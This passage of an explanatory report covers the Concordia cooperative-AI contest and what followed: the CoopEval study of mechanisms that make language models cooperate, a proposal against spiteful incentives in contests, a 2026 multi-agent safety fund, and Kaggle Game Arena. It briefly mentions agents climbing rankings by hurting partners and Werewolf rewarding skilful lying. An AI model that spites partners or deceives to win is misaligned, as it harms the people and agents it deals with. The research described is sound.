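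The United Nations University has also built a web application that lets people run Concordia simulations without writing code. It released the source code in 2026, as announced in *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*. This could bring in social scientists who would have struggled with the contest's software.

Researchers still use Melting Pot's games to test trained agents. For example, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six of them, including Clean Up, to study how agents adapt to new teammates and opponents. The Melting Pot contest may have contributed little to this continued use, because the library already had a published set of games and a testing method before the contest began.

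### A participant's follow-up

*CoopEval* has a more direct link to Concordia. Emanuel Tewolde, one of the paper's two lead authors, took part in the contest, and *CoopEval* credits Concordia with shifting attention to language models in social dilemmas. It tests six language models in four short games with explicit payoffs, rather than in the contest's stories, to find which rule changes lead them to cooperate.

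One of the games is the same Prisoner's Dilemma that the two villages faced, with 1 point added to every score. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Tewolde and colleagues study four ways to change this game.

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and again, without knowing which round will be the last.
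- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners each round but can see how those partners behaved before.
- **Mediation:** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- **Contract:** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For repetition, suppose another round follows with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 2/(1 − δ) points in total. One who defects now gets 3 points at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when:

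2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2

A mediator can produce the same result in a single round. Suppose it promises to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating without the mediator. So B does best by delegating, and the same is true for A.

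A contract can go further by requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that player 2 points. A lone defector then keeps only 1 point, and the cooperator ends up with 2. As a result, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an outcome is better for every player than a stable outcome of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can make those better payoffs stable among rational players. The mechanisms can make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, so the researchers also tested what language models do in practice.

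In the original games, all six models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before answering. Contracts and mediation were the most effective remedies. Repetition worked less well when partners changed. Similarly, the first-round leader in the Concordia Contest did badly against new partners in the final. Google's Gemini 3 models performed best overall.

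The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. This selection increased cooperation under the four mechanisms, whereas in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma it would favour models that defect. The models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest, so they seem to have cooperated because the mechanisms made it worthwhile.

These results offer some evidence about newer models, but they don't show how those models would have done in Concordia. *CoopEval* tells each player the payoffs, while an agent in Concordia had to work out what was at stake from a story and persuade others in conversation. Concordia's entrants tried to build more cooperative agents, while Tewolde and colleagues try to build rules under which even selfish agents cooperate. The second approach may be more useful when a company can't control how others design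 their agents.

### A proposal, but no second contest

The foundation did not announce a successor to Concordia on its blog in the two years after the contest opened. Other organisers continued the series of NeurIPS contests on social skills with MindGames and GLEE, which used different games and scoring rules.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026) gives advice for a future contest. In it, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses how an agent can move up a ranking by hurting its partners, a problem that Concordia's final may have had.

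Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Agents in group A play only against agents in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Agents are then never ranked against anyone they play, so they have no reason to spoil a partner's result.

The split provides less information about each agent. With 40 entrants, each would meet 20 others instead of 39. In a final like Concordia's, with six players, each would meet only three. Oesterheld expects spite to matter more when there are few entrants, because any given opponent is more likely to be a close rival. The split would therefore help most in a small final, which already produces the least data about each agent.

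Publishing the agents lets anyone run all of them against one another and announce an overall winner. If entrants cared about that unofficial ranking, they would again have a reason to be spiteful. A future contest might therefore have to be less open than Concordia about its agents.

The split would not solve every problem with rankings. Oesterheld also notes that entrants may prefer risky strategies when only the top places bring rewards. An agent with a 10% chance of scoring 100 and a 90% chance of scoring 0 averages 10 points, but it could win a contest in which an agent that always scored 90 would win no prize.

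### The 2026 safety fund

In June 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the subject with much more money. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. The company's partners were the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

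Google DeepMind gives its reasons in the announcement. It expects millions of agents to soon negotiate and trade with one another, and says that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation and that no single company can make such systems safe.

Researchers could apply for grants of up to $300,000, or of $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Even a smaller grant could be several times larger than Concordia's prizes and computing support combined. The funders set a deadline of 8 August and planned to choose recipients in the autumn.

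The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, puts new test environments first because progress in the other areas depends on them. It says simple games and simulated societies have produced important progress but have serious limits. It asks for environments where agents based on frontier models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memories, budgets and ways to communicate.

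The call does not mention Concordia, but its five requirements show how far the contest was from what the funders now want.

| What the funders want | What the Concordia contest offered |
|---|---|
| Realistic numbers of agents with varied tools and knowledge | Small groups of agents without outside tools |
| Behaviour close to that of frontier agents | One model with 9 billion parameters |
| Evidence about when results apply outside the simulation | No comparison with real deployments |
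| Safe study of dangerous group behaviour | A simulated world in text |
| Results that others can reproduce | Public code, scenarios and agents |

Concordia did well on the last two and poorly on the first three, partly because a test with frontier models and long interactions would cost far more per game.

Schmidt Sciences also invites research on whether small models can stand in for frontier models in large simulations. If small models make the same kinds of choices as large ones, organisers building on Concordia could use them to keep costs down and still learn about the most capable agents. If small models choose differently, as seems likely for tasks that need careful reasoning, results from a model like Gemma 2 would be a poor guide to how those agents behave.

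### Kaggle Game Arena

Developers' best models compete publicly in a different kind of contest. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena, a platform where general-purpose models play strategic games, starting with chess. For the main ranking, every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

Chess is a game of pure conflict, so it does not reward cooperation, and neither does the two-player poker that Game Arena added in early 2026. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) says that in poker "the challenge isn't about building alliances".

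Werewolf, which the platform added at the same time, comes closer to cooperation. It works much like Secret Mafia in MindGames, with hidden werewolves instead of the mafia. Google describes it as the platform's first team game, in which the villagers have to work together. Models therefore benefit from sharing information and persuading their teammates.

But Werewolf rewards cooperation only within a team. Villagers all want the same result, and whatever helps them hurts the werewolves. Unlike a merchant in Fruitville, a model playing Werewolf never has to reach a deal with someone whose interests partly differ from its own. It also has to lie well when it is a werewolf, so a high score may reflect skill at deception as much as teamwork.

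Therefore, none of these three games would show whether a model leaves an independent partner better off. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The platform shows that frontier models can take part in public contests with many matches. The organisers could add a mixed-motive game and report the partner's gains alongside the model's.

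### Building a field, or an academic exercise?

One reading of this record is that contests build a research field that developers later draw on. People who met the subject through Concordia kept working on it. Tewolde went on to co-lead *CoopEval*, and a team called In2AI, probably the group behind in2ai_megamind, won much of MindGames a year later. Neither would have needed to work at a frontier developer to do this.

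The Cooperative AI Foundation also has continuing ties to Google DeepMind. Thore Graepel, a senior researcher at the company, joined the foundation's board in October 2025, according to the foundation. The two organisations then worked together on the 2026 fund. One of the three documents that inspired the fund was the foundation's 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI agents, whose authors included the Concordia organisers Smith, Hammond, Clifton, Khan and Leibo.

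On the other reading, the contests remained academic exercises. Their rankings came from small models or trained game-players, and the follow-up work came mostly from universities and people already involved. The fund does not cite the contest as a reason it was created. The researchers behind the fund had been writing about cooperation between AI systems for years, and might have launched it without Concordia.

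Concordia seems to have helped some researchers enter the field, which the foundation later described as its main goal. Its scenarios and ranking have had much less visible use, even though the organisers had promised on the contest page that the contest would help establish consensus on how to measure cooperation. Google DeepMind is a special case because it helped create the contest and did not have to be persuaded that the subject mattered. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a developer with no part in the contest tested its flagship models on the scenarios and published the results.
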